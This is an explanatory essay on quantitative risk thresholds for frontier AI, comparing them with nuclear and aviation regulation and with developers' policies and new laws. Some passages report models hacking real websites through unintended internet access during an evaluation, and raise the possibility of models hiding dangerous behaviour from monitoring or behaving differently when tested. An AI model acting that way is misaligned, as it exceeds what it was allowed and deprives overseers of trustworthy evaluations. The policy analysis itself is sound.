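Like Rasmussen's team, AI risk modellers break a disaster that has never happened into steps, and their stated ranges are probably too narrow. SaferAI's models, for example, leave out defenders' responses and most of the connections between factors, much as the Reactor Safety Study dealt poorly with common causes. If the nuclear pattern holds, the first AI models will be better at finding neglected weak points than at measuring the total risk. SaferAI's finding that AI shifts the main obstacle in a ransomware attack from one step to another could be useful even if its dollar figures are wrong by a factor of ten.

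The analogy is weaker when it comes to the source of the numbers. Engineers can measure a pump's failure rate on thousands of similar pumps. Jackson and colleagues point out that the classical method also assumes that analysts can list most of the ways a system might fail, which is reasonable for a reactor but not for a language model that people use for almost anything. Brown and Cox's objection to using such methods for terrorism also applies here, because criminals look for weaknesses and a future AI system might do the same.

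Reactors also stay much the same for decades, so each year of operation provides evidence about the next, and a hundred reactors provide a hundred reactor-years of evidence annually. But companies replace their leading AI models within months, and each year provides only one observation of whether AI causes a global catastrophe. Jackson and colleagues' workshop therefore favoured recording the assumptions behind every estimate and revising the risk model when one of them fails, for example when a much more capable system is released or a new kind of attack appears.

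Cybercrime is the exception. Criminals attempt a huge number of attacks every year, and many succeed. If companies and insurers recorded them consistently, AI modellers could learn within a year or two whether their estimates of common attacks were roughly right. The nuclear industry needed decades after 1975, and three severe accidents, to learn as much about its estimates of meltdowns.

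## How would decisions follow from an estimate?

A risk estimate can take any value, but the decision that depends on it is often whether to release a model. A decision rule, which sets in advance what a company will do at each estimate, therefore needs a threshold, and nearly identical models can still fall on opposite sides of it.

With a risk estimate, people can set a threshold by weighing what a safeguard costs against how much harm it prevents, rather than by describing what a model can do. Many release decisions are also matters of degree. A developer can hire more people to watch for misuse, admit fewer customers or give defenders a longer head start, and adjust each of these as the estimate changes.

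### When a safeguard pays for itself

On average, a safeguard is worth buying when it prevents more harm than it costs. If a disaster has probability *p* and would do harm *L*, and a safeguard costing *C* removes a fraction *r* of the probability, the average harm prevented is *r* × *p* × *L*. The safeguard therefore pays when

*p* > *C* ÷ (*r* × *L*)

This is the cost-loss rule, which weather forecasters use to work out when a farmer should pay to protect crops from frost.

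Suppose a monitoring programme costs $20 million a year and halves the chance of a $10 billion harm. It is worth the money when the yearly chance of the harm is above $20 million ÷ (0.5 × $10 billion), or 0.4%. At a chance of 1%, it prevents an average of $50 million of harm a year. At 0.2%, it prevents only $10 million, half its cost. The programme will usually look like a waste afterwards, because even without monitoring, a disaster with a 0.4% yearly chance does not happen in an average of 249 years out of 250.

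Under this rule, safeguards can also scale with risk. If the developer can buy more safeguards that each cost $20 million and halve the remaining chance, the second is worth buying when the original chance is above 0.8%, the third when it is above 1.6%, and the threshold doubles again for each further safeguard.

| Chance without safeguards | Safeguards worth buying | Chance that remains |
|---|---|---|
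| 0.3% | 0 | 0.3% |
| 0.5% | 1 | 0.25% |
| 1% | 2 | 0.25% |
| 3% | 3 | 0.375% |
| 10% | 5 | 0.31% |

The remaining chance never exceeds 0.4%, because above that level another safeguard would save more than it costs. In practice, halving the chance again tends to cost more each time, and a trick that defeats one safeguard may defeat the next.

Withholding the model removes the risk of releasing it, but people also lose the benefits. If those benefits are worth $1 billion a year, the rule favours withholding the model only when the chance of the $10 billion harm is above 10%. At 9% it favours release, though few regulators would accept that chance of such a disaster. Because the rule is based only on expected harm, a regulator who wants to give large disasters extra weight could count each dollar of disaster damage as five, which would lower the break-even point to 2%. The regulator could also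 set a maximum acceptable chance of disaster, regardless of the benefits.

Koessler and colleagues found that few regulators set their limits by systematically comparing costs and benefits. Most seem to copy other industries or countries. Shipping regulators are an exception. They calculated aviation's benefit for each death it risks, using airlines' revenue to measure the benefit, and applied the same ratio to ships. This would work less well for AI, because revenue leaves out benefits such as scientific discoveries.

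### Median, mean or upper bound

Suppose a regulator rules that no model may have more than a 1% chance a year of causing over $1 billion of harm. For a new model, analysts give a lognormal distribution for this chance, with a median of 0.5% and a 90% range from 0.05% to 5%. The mean is about 1.3%, since a range this wide makes the mean 2.66 times the median. The model therefore passes if the regulator compares the median with the limit, but fails if it uses the mean.

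| Figure compared with the 1% limit | Value | Result | Highest median that would pass with the same relative spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.5% | Pass | 1% |
| Mean | 1.3% | Fail | 0.38% |
| Upper end of the 90% range | 5% | Fail | 0.1% |

A rule based on the median is hard to defend because it ignores how far the true figure might exceed the limit. In this example, there is a 31% chance that the true figure is over the limit, and the median would be the same whether the figure in those cases was 1.1% or 50%. A developer also gains nothing under this rule by reducing the uncertainty.

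The mean is arguably the best estimate of the chance of a disaster next year. If 1,000 models had this same estimate and the analysts were well calibrated, some models would have a yearly chance near 0.05% and others near 5%, and together they would cause about 13 disasters a year, not five. But the mean can depend heavily on one opinion. If eight experts say 0.2% and a ninth says 10%, the mean is again about 1.3%, and the ninth expert's estimate alone keeps the model off the market.

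An upper-bound rule puts the burden of proof on the developer and rewards research that narrows the estimate. If better tests narrowed the range to a factor of two either way, its upper end would fall to 1% and the model would just meet the limit, even though the median stayed the same. But AI risk estimates are so uncertain that the rule could block almost every model. And since experts' ranges tend to be too narrow, the true risk would exceed the stated upper bound more often than the range implies.

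Raman and colleagues advise building a margin of safety into thresholds to allow for uncertainty in the estimates. Rules based on the mean or the upper bound do this automatically, since a wider range requires the median to be further below the limit. The mean is the right figure for deciding whether a safeguard is worth its cost, because gains and losses average out over many such decisions. An upper bound makes more sense for a harm so large that society might not recover, since there would be no later decisions to average it with.

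### Limits in aviation and nuclear power

Aviation's limit of one in a billion per flight hour is the strictest of several. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, sorts failures by their effects and sets lower probability limits for the worse ones.

| Effect of the failure | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|
| Minor: slightly more work for the crew or some discomfort | About 1 in 1,000 |
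| Major: much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic: several deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

Manufacturers must also show that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, however improbable that failure is. The FAA generally considers a calculation alone insufficient to show that a catastrophe is improbable enough, because the calculation is uncertain.

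The FAA exempts some emergency evacuation equipment from the probability limits. Evacuations happen in so many different ways that nobody can work out the probabilities, so the agency requires particular design features or reliability tests instead. An AI regulator could similarly set numerical limits for common cybercrime and require specific safeguards for dangers that nobody can quantify.

Britain's nuclear regulator sets two limits for the yearly risk of death, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million. If the risk falls between them, the operator must make it "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). According to Koessler and colleagues, this usually means reducing the risk until the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

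In effect, ALARP is the cost-loss rule with a weight in favour of safety. Suppose 10,000 people near a plant each face a yearly risk of death of 1 in 100,000, and new equipment would halve it. The equipment would prevent an average of 0.05 deaths a year, worth $500,000 if the regulator values preventing a death at $10 million. At $600,000 a year, the equipment would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test, but under ALARP the operator would probably have to buy it, because $600,000 is not grossly more than $500,000. Critics quoted by Koessler and colleagues call the principle vague and say it encourages excessive caution and stifles innovation.

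The British limits are less rigid than they look. The regulator renamed its Basic Safety Limits "Levels" and now treats them as targets, apart from those that are also legal limits, according to *The new safety assessment principles*, an account of an earlier revision of the principles by the consultancy Risktec. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's consultation draft, *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), allows inspectors to concentrate mainly on the hazard when it is great or when knowledge of the risk is uncertain. Both conditions apply to frontier AI, where concentrating on the hazard would mean concentrating on capabilities.

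The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission based its safety goals on the other risks people face. Under its 1986 policy, a reactor accident should add no more than 0.1% to a nearby resident's risk of sudden death from all other accidents. Accidents kill roughly 1 in 2,000 Americans a year, so the goal is about 1 in 2 million a year. Nobody could observe a risk that small directly, so the commission's staff also use a limit on how likely a reactor's core is to be damaged, 1 in 10,000 per year.

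When an operator wants to change a plant, the commission weighs both the increase in risk and the total risk. Under its Regulatory Guide 1.174, it will normally consider a change that raises the yearly chance of core damage by less than 1 in a million, even if the operator has not calculated the total. It will consider an increase of up to 1 in 100,000 only if the total stays below 1 in 10,000, and it does not normally consider larger increases. A similar rule for AI could restrain the "risk creep" that comes from judging each model only against its predecessors, because companies could add modest amounts of risk only until the total reached the limit.

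An AI regulator could not simply copy the limits used in other industries. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly chance of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country. In the epidemic survey, the median expert thought that certain AI abilities would add 1.2 percentage points to the yearly chance of an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people. That increase is 12,000 times the most lenient limit, for at least a hundred times as many deaths. The comparison is rough because industrial limits usually apply to a single site or activity. Still, a regulator who adopted even the most lenient limit would have to reject either AI with those abilities or the experts' estimate.

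### Sharing a limit between models and companies

Aviation's one-in-a-billion limit comes from dividing a larger allowance among possible failures. The International Federation of Airworthiness starts from an objective of less than one accident per 10 million flight hours for all of an aircraft's systems together. If a typical large aircraft has 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident, each is allowed a hundredth of that rate, or one accident per billion flight hours.

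Regulators can also limit only the total risk. American rocket launches once had to meet a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of three dangers: explosive debris, toxic gas and blast. Koessler and colleagues report that regulators replaced these with a combined limit of 100 in a million. The total allowed risk barely changed, but a launch could now offset more risk from debris with less risk from gas.

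A risk limit applied to each AI model separately would let the total risk grow with the number of models. If ten companies each released a model with a 0.5% yearly chance of causing a $1 billion disaster, every model would meet a 1% limit, but the yearly chance of at least one disaster would be 4.9% if the risks were independent. To keep the total at 1%, each company's model could have only about a 0.1% chance.

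But the risks may not be independent. If all ten models are equally useful to the same criminals, the criminals need only one of them, and the total may be little more than 0.5%. A budget of 0.1% per company would then be far too strict. Judging each model only by the risk it adds would be too lenient, since the first company would use half the budget and the other nine almost none, however careless they were. Koessler and colleagues warn that if companies can count their competitors' expected models as part of the baseline, each might behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. A regulator would therefore need an estimate for all the models together, as well as one for each.

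The regulator would also have to divide the budget among companies. Equal shares would be simple but would give a company with a million users the same allowance as one with a billion. Companies could instead trade their shares, as factories trade pollution permits, so that most of the reduction in risk would come from the companies that can achieve it most cheaply. Open-weight models are harder to fit into a budget because a company cannot recall copies that people have downloaded, as it could withdraw a model running on its own servers. An open model could therefore keep using up the budget for years.

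A budget also needs a time period. Koessler and colleagues suggest that 12 months might suit AI companies' business cycle but note that developing a biological weapon can take several years, so a one-year estimate could miss the harm completely.

### Using risk to set capability thresholds

Koessler and colleagues think that, for now, capability thresholds should remain the main trigger for decisions, and that risk thresholds should help set them. A company or regulator would first choose a limit on risk. Risk modellers would then estimate how capable a model would have to be to exceed that limit, and which safeguards would bring the risk back below it. When a new model arrived, the company would only have to test its capabilities.

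In the earlier worked example, a model that could solve the middle of five benchmark tasks added $99.6 million of harm a year. Suppose the limit is $50 million a year, and a model that could solve only the two easiest tasks would add $40 million. The capability threshold would then be the middle task. A company could release a model below that threshold without extra safeguards. A model that reached it would need safeguards that at least halved the added harm, to $49.8 million or less.

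Basing thresholds on risk estimates would make them consistent across different dangers. A company might now accept much more risk in cybersecurity than in biology without knowing it. Koessler and colleagues observed in 2024 that companies seemed to set their thresholds by asking whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm, not how likely that was. Ignoring likelihood can make a threshold too strict, for instance when society already has good defences.

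A threshold that comes from an unreliable estimate is unreliable too, so this approach still has the problems of risk modelling. Its advantage is that analysts make the estimate before any particular model is waiting for release, so outsiders have time to review it. But the threshold can go out of date. If the number of criminal gangs doubles, so does the harm from a model just below the threshold, but the capability test gives the same result. Koessler and colleagues therefore also see a use for estimating a new model's risk directly, in case the capability thresholds miss something.

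In their proposal, an estimate above a risk threshold could oblige a company to run further tests or to notify its board or a regulator, who might have the power to veto the release. The estimate alone would not settle the decision. Jackson and colleagues similarly describe probabilities that would trigger an audit or a pause in deployment. Responses like these limit the harm from errors, since a false alarm that leads to an audit wastes a few weeks, while one that leads to a ban could deprive people of a useful model for years.

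### Absolute prohibitions

Touzet and colleagues argue that some harms are so severe that their probability must be zero. They examined nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines, and found that all five combine probabilities with fixed pass-or-fail requirements. An airliner, for example, must still be able to climb if an engine fails at the worst moment of take-off, however rarely that happens. Bank regulators mostly rely on probabilities but also check whether a bank would survive a particular severe recession.

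The US Navy's submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, doesn't accept probability estimates as evidence that a hull will stay watertight, because nobody can verify them. To certify the hull, engineers must provide evidence that others can verify, such as measurements and test results. Engineers do use probability estimates for new technologies without a track record, such as lithium-ion batteries, but only to improve the design.

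Touzet and colleagues want similar proof for the most serious AI risks, but they acknowledge that nobody can yet provide it. A nuclear engineer can show that a reactor would withstand each of the worst credible accidents, but AI developers have no complete list of accidents to test against. A model may also get around a safety rule, and testers can't safely stage a real loss of control. Touzet and colleagues therefore call for research into AI systems that developers could prove safe. Until that research succeeds, strictly requiring proof would in effect ban the most capable models.

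The other industries don't achieve zero risk either. Two engines can fail on the same flight, and a pressure hull that passes every test can still have a hidden flaw. Engineers prove that a design meets a particular requirement, which makes a disaster less likely but still possible. Jackson and colleagues describe treaties against chemical weapons and landmines as forerunners of proposed "red lines" for AI. These treaties likewise forbid acts that inspectors can look for, such as keeping a stockpile.

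AI developers could meet some requirements of this kind now. A regulator could require, as in aviation, that no single failed safeguard be enough to allow a catastrophe. Testers could switch off each safeguard in turn and see whether the others still stopped them from getting dangerous help. Outsiders could repeat the test, and developers could not use an optimistic risk estimate to excuse a failure, though a pass would not prove that the model was safe. The regulator could then apply a limit on estimated risk to the models that passed, and use the cost-loss rule to choose further safeguards for those below the limit.

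### A dollar estimate and a yes-or-no trigger

In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola and colleagues propose minimum thresholds that all the leading companies would share. For cybersecurity, they estimate how the harm from a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would depend on who could use it. SaferAI's risk models don't account for who has access.

The calculation starts with a baseline of $500 billion a year in cybercrime damage, divided among ten kinds of attack. For each kind, it multiplies estimates of the extra attempts AI would cause, their success rate and the damage per success. For ransomware and similar break-ins at large companies, it assumes 5,000 extra attempts, a 60% success rate and $4 million of damage per success, or $12 billion a year. It then adjusts the total for each form of release. The ranges in the table show the effect of varying the baseline from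 $100 billion to $1 trillion.

| Who can use the model | Added harm per year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone, with downloadable weights | $135.8 billion | $27.2–271.6 billion |
| Anyone, through the developer's servers | $67.9 billion | $13.6–135.8 billion |
| Anyone, with safety filters | $39.3 billion | $7.9–78.7 billion |
| Vetted customers only | $0.32 billion | $0.06–0.63 billion |
| The developer's own staff | Less than $0.01 billion | Less than $0.01 billion |

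Anterola and colleagues compare these figures with $1 billion a year. The figure for public access is far above that amount even with the lowest baseline. To get below it, safeguards would have to reduce criminals' effective access to about 1.5% of what public access gives them. In the table, vetting customers appears to be enough, but the researchers guessed the adjustments for each form of release, and they say only an audit could show whether real vetting works that well.

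The totals could be too high because they leave out the help that AI gives defenders, though Anterola and colleagues calculate that about $18 billion would remain even if AI defences cancelled all the extra harm from the least skilled attackers. The totals could also be too low because they count only extra attacks, not the help AI would give with attacks that criminals would have made anyway. In the large-company example, the baseline is 50,000 attempts with a 50% success rate. If AI also raised the success rate of those attempts to 60%, the extra successes would do another $20 billion of damage, more than the $12 billion in the estimate.

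The comparison with $1 billion also mixes two units. The figure comes from a California law, where it refers to the damage from a single incident, while the table gives annual totals. Most of the $67.9 billion comes from frauds and break-ins that are individually small. Phishing alone accounts for $19.2 billion, from about 1.9 million thefts of $10,000 each. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch and use the $1 billion only as a rough reference point.

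The mismatch can reverse the decision. Only two of the ten kinds of attack cause more than $1 billion in damage per success on average, and the inputs imply that public access would add about 0.0026 such successes a year. On that basis, the chance of an extra billion-dollar incident is about 0.26%, well within a 1% limit, although the yearly total is 68 times the reference amount. But kinds of attack with lower average damage can also produce billion-dollar incidents. The inputs imply 0.35 extra attacks a year through software suppliers or online services, with average damage of $500 million. If one in ten of those exceeded $1 billion, they would add about 3.5 percentage points and exceed the limit. The estimate doesn't include the spread of damage within each kind of attack, so it isn't enough to determine whether the risk is within the limit.

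Anterola and colleagues would require stronger safeguards once a model could complete the 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network from start to finish within a fixed computing budget, rather than use these calculations as the trigger. They argue that going from no completions to some marks a real change, since no model had managed it before 2026. They also expect less argument over a yes-or-no test than over a figure such as 5%, which someone would have to defend. The first two models to pass, GPT-5.5 (two completions in ten attempts) and Mythos Preview (six), were also the ones that OpenAI and Britain's AI Security Institute had separately identified as crossing an important threshold.

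The trigger has little connection with the dollar estimate. With the same inputs, a model that never completed the simulated attack would still add $49.9 billion of harm a year under public access, because most of the harm comes from simpler crimes. Models would therefore have exceeded a $1 billion limit long before they passed the test. Anterola and colleagues say their case for the test does not depend on the dollar figures.

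Even a yes-or-no test has some uncertainty, because a model can succeed once by luck. To guard against this, Anterola and colleagues would act only when the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate is above zero. With the type of interval they chose, however, a single success always meets this condition. One success in ten attempts, for example, gives a lower end of about 0.25%. Missing a real capability is the more worrying error, because a model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 60% chance of failing all ten attempts. With 60 attempts, that chance falls below 5%, so the rule needs to specify the number of attempts.

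Anterola and colleagues propose a more cautious trigger for biology. It would apply when the 90th percentile of the estimated increase in an attacker's chance of success was above a set level, such as a doubling, so a 10% chance of an increase that large would be enough. They cannot use this trigger yet because nobody has produced the expert estimates it requires.

For AI that speeds up AI research, they do not estimate harm. Their threshold is progress at five times the normal rate for at least three months. They chose it because it gives 12 months of extra progress, the same as a year at double the normal rate, which is roughly Anthropic's threshold. On the index of general ability that Anthropic used, Mythos Preview scored 16 points more than a model released 134 days earlier. That is about 2.7 times the earlier rate of progress, which is below the threshold of five times.

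A newer version of Mythos Preview has since completed both of the institute's simulated networks, so the lowest cyber threshold no longer distinguishes the leading models. Anterola and colleagues propose higher thresholds for finding flaws without human help and for breaking into well-defended targets. But none of these tests can determine whether a company should offer a model to everyone or only to vetted customers, because that depends on how often criminals get through identity checks, evade monitoring or steal a customer's account. There may be no public data for many of these rates.

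## Do developers and regulators use such estimates, and who should make them?

Leading AI developers now publish assessments of catastrophic risk, but they mostly give their conclusions in words. Lawmakers in California and New York have defined a catastrophe by deaths and dollar damage without setting the highest probability they would allow. That leaves each developer, which earns money from releasing its models, to estimate their risk and decide how much is acceptable.

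### Anthropic's retreat from levels

Of the leading developers, Anthropic has moved furthest from tiers. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, set out AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which matched capability levels with required safeguards. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause if it couldn't put the safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

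Anthropic then loosened the scheme in stages. From October 2024, "ASL" referred only to safeguards, not models. In March 2025, the company dropped the idea of always defining the next level's tests in advance, because capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". It rewrote the whole policy in February 2026. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July 8, the levels remain only as names for safeguards already in use. Anthropic found a fixed list of controls for future models too rigid, and now recommends that developers make a strong argument that their models won't make a catastrophe significantly more likely.

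The policy still has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns misaligned AI (systems that act against their developers' intentions) in high-stakes settings, and one concerns AI that automates research. Crossing a threshold calls for a stronger argument. But Anthropic no longer promises to meet these standards regardless of what its competitors do. It reasons that if careful companies paused alone, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace.

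Ambiguous thresholds were part of the reason for the change. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) judged that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was below the threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that this was becoming harder to establish and required more subjective judgement than it would like. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway.

The new wording of that threshold also proved hard to interpret and apply. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), a model crossed it if it could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one. Some readers wondered whether this meant doubling the rate of progress or doubling researchers' productivity, so the April version specified the rate of progress. In July, Anthropic added that steady or slowing progress would not count, even if it was dramatically faster than it would have been without AI.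 The company acknowledges that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

### Risk Reports

Anthropic's policy now requires it to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. For each danger, the report must assess the risk that remains after safeguards and discuss whether any model has crossed a threshold. It must also explain why the benefits justify the risks. If the company's case depends heavily on the argument that competitors' models are dangerous anyway, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must both approve the report. Anthropic's website says the reports "quantify risk", but the policy doesn't require a probability.

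The main ratings in 2026 were verbal.

| Date | Risk | Anthropic's rating |
|---|---|---|
| February | Sabotage by AI models | Very low but not negligible |
| February | Automated research | Very low |
| February | Known kinds of chemical and biological weapons | Very low but not negligible |
| February | New kinds of chemical and biological weapons | Low, with substantial uncertainty |
| April | Overall risk from Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
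| August | Misalignment in high-stakes settings | Low |

The April rating shows how little a label can convey. Anthropic thought the risk had risen but still rated it "very low", so it had to add a phrase to note the increase. By August the label had changed as well, and Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents. Readers can tell that the risk rose both times, but not whether it doubled or rose a hundredfold.

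Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report* uses some numbers to explain which dangers matter. It counts sabotage as a priority if the sabotage could raise the likelihood of a global catastrophe by, for example, 50% or more. Without a baseline, the absolute increase is unclear. A 50% rise takes a 0.1% chance to 0.15% and a 10% chance to 15%, and the second increase is a hundred times larger.

The August *Risk Report* (2026) comes much closer to the methods of risk modellers. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, quotes its central argument about misalignment, which starts from expected harm. Anthropic divides the main risk into three kinds of misalignment: kinds it already knows about, unknown kinds that would appear across many situations, and unknown kinds that would appear only in particular circumstances. For each of them,

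risk = probability that it occurs × expected harm if it does × fraction of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

Anthropic then fills in the formula with verbal estimates. For instance, it considers severe and widespread unknown misalignment "very unlikely" and the resulting harm "somewhat likely" to be mitigated.

Terms such as "very unlikely" cover a wide range of probabilities. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change defines "very unlikely" as any probability up to 10%. If safeguards would fail to prevent 40% of the harm from misalignment, a 10% chance of misalignment gives an expected harm equal to 4% of the full catastrophe. A 0.1% chance, which is also "very unlikely", gives 0.04%, and few people would call both risks low.

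The claims also depend on one another. One is that the models probably can't hide dangerous behaviour from Anthropic's monitoring, and the company accepts that many of the others would fail if this were false. thezvi doubts that Anthropic would notice if it were. Anthropic's models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times during an evaluation, and in three incidents they hacked real websites, but the company found out only through a later review. He also thinks the formula is true by definition and that nobody knows how to measure its terms.

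The February ratings relied on safeguards that had a large gap. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) describes how the filters meant to block help with biological weapons were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over about 11 months. Anthropic revised its February verdict in August. If a numerical model had included the share of use covered by filters, anyone could have corrected that figure and seen how much the estimated risk changed. The model would not have revealed the gap itself, because it would have contained the same false assumption.

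### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI keeps its High and Critical levels and describes the remaining risk in words. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership decides. Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI may relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the overall danger had changed, and would have to announce the decision publicly.

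Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets Critical Capability Levels, several of which already refer to risk in the September 2025 version. For example, a model reaches the first cybersecurity level if it helps attackers enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". This is worded like a risk threshold, but Google gives no figure for the harm, so its staff have to decide how much is severe. When a model reaches a level, the company prepares a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable, and an internal body decides whether the argument is good enough.

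*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, December 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and a company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%. One gap shared by nearly all the frameworks was the lack of a quantitative risk tolerance, a numerical statement of how much risk the company will accept.

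SaferAI builds quantitative risk models, so its criteria unsurprisingly reward them. A company with strong safeguards but no numerical limit would lose marks even if its models were safer than a rival's. The scores also predate Anthropic's new policy. But the finding about risk tolerance doesn't depend on how the reviewers weighted their criteria, because anyone can check whether the frameworks give a number.

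### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act defines risk the same way safety engineers do. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models can show that they comply with it by following the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which calls for both risk estimates and tiers.

Under the code, a developer first models how each major danger could lead to harm. It then estimates the probability and severity of that harm, and can express them in almost any form. The code's examples include a single word such as "moderate", a matrix that combines "unlikely" with "high" impact, and ranges of percentages and euros. Anthropic's ratings and SaferAI's dollar ranges would therefore both be acceptable formats.

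To decide whether a risk is acceptable, the developer normally defines measurable tiers based on capabilities, including at least one that its model hasn't reached. It can add risk estimates to the definitions, and it must leave a margin of safety. It also has to justify its choice of tiers to the EU's AI Office. Regulators could use this process to ask for better estimates over time, but a developer can comply without stating a probability.

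California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve particular dangers, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control. Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess these risks, and they can use tiers of capability to do so.

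The definition gives only one part of an exceedance limit, the amount of harm. It sets no time period or maximum probability, and "material" could mean a chance of 5% or 0.01%. California also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. The rule may discourage lying, but it could also encourage vagueness, because a lawyer would find it easier to defend "low" than "0.3%" after a disaster.

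In June 2025, New York's legislature went further by passing a version of the RAISE Act that would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an "unreasonable risk" of at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. This would have been a legal limit on risk, although courts would have had to decide what was unreasonable. Amendments later removed the prohibition and matched the definition of catastrophe to California's. The law takes effect in January 2027.

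### One in 100 or one in 100,000

In January 1986, the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the accident, asked people at NASA how likely they were to lose a shuttle on any given flight. Working engineers said about 1 in 100, while managers said about 1 in 100,000. Feynman pointed out that at the managers' rate, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

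The flight record at the time couldn't settle the disagreement. There had been 24 flights without a loss, which would happen 79% of the time even if the risk was 1 in 100 per flight. By the end of the programme, NASA had lost two shuttles in 135 flights. If the managers had been right, the chance of losing two or more would have been about one in a million. NASA later estimated the risk on the early flights at roughly 1 in 10, so the engineers had been too optimistic as well.

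Feynman also asked three engineers and their manager to write down the chance that an engine failure would end a flight. Two engineers wrote the equivalent of 1 in 200, and the third wrote 1 in 300. The manager wrote that he couldn't quantify it and listed his reasons for confidence, such as past experience and quality control. When Feynman pressed him, he gave 1 in 100,000. His first answer sounded sensible, but nobody could have told from it that he thought the risk was several hundred times lower than his engineers did.

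Feynman suggested that the managers may have given their figure to reassure the government and keep the shuttle funded, or may have sincerely believed it because they were so out of touch with their engineers. An AI company could understate risk for either reason, and rules against lying would prevent only deliberate understatement.

During the Apollo programme, General Electric calculated a less than 5% chance of landing people on the moon and bringing them back. According to a 1989 account in *IEEE Spectrum*, NASA's administrator feared that such numbers would do great damage, and the agency largely avoided them until after *Challenger*. The estimate was far too pessimistic, since six of the seven attempted landings succeeded. But by avoiding such estimates, NASA lost a way to challenge its managers' optimism.

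### How a limit rewards low estimates

A limit on estimated risk gives developers a reason to seek low estimates, which they can get without falsifying anything. In the earlier example of nine experts, one expert's high estimate pushed the mean over the 1% limit, and a developer that happened not to invite that expert would have reported 0.2%.

A developer could also commission several honest estimates and use the lowest. If modellers' errors are lognormal and 90% of estimates are within a factor of ten of the true risk, the lowest of three independent estimates would typically be about a third of the true risk.

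Competition between developers has the same effect. Suppose ten companies each have a model with a 2% chance of causing a disaster, and the limit is 1%. With errors of the same size, each company has about a 31% chance of getting an estimate below the limit. If the errors are independent, there is a 98% chance that at least one company passes, even though its model is no safer than the others. A regulator that saw all ten estimates could avoid most of this problem by pooling them instead of judging each company separately.

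Commercial pressure makes honest errors harder to correct. The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026) reports that Anthropic planned to warn potential investors about catastrophic risks, while stressing that it needs to keep releasing models to stay competitive. Investors can sue over dangers that a company leaves out of such a filing, so it has good reason to mention the worst outcomes. But a general warning does a company much less harm than admitting that a particular product has a 2% chance of causing a disaster.

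### Are capability tests harder to game?

A developer that wants a low score on a capability test can give the model less computing time or weaker tools, or stop testing once it has a reassuring result. Developers can also underestimate a model's capabilities by accident. In a review of its first year under the scaling policy, Anthropic found that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step, though it thought the effect was probably small.

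The model being tested might also distort the results. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 and disagreed mainly about how well Anthropic's tests could detect misalignment. One reason was that the model might behave differently when it recognised a test. Any such distortion would carry over into risk estimates based on the tests.

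Companies can also change their thresholds. thezvi expects that if a model technically crossed a threshold but seemed harmless, its developer would rewrite the threshold or find a way to ignore it. He also expects companies to act if a model was obviously dangerous but technically below the threshold. Those decisions might be sensible, but the thresholds would no longer be binding.

Anthropic's changes show how hard it is for outsiders to judge a revision. In May 2026, the company narrowed its threshold for new biological weapons to models that could replace scarce expert knowledge, which thezvi worries could exclude other ways of helping an attacker. It also lowered the harm required, from catastrophes far worse than Covid-19 to ones at least comparable to it. The first change makes the threshold harder for a model to meet and the second makes it easier, and nobody can say which matters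 more without estimating the risk.

People don't always agree more about whether a model has crossed a threshold than about how much risk it poses. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low. But it disagreed about a threshold meant to give early warning, finding it plausible that the models had already crossed it. However, the two organisations might also have disagreed about the risk if they had given numbers instead of calling it low.

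A narrow test with a fixed procedure is still harder to game than a risk model, because outsiders can repeat it. But most company thresholds are less precise and require someone to judge whether a model can "significantly help" an attacker.

### Checking the estimates

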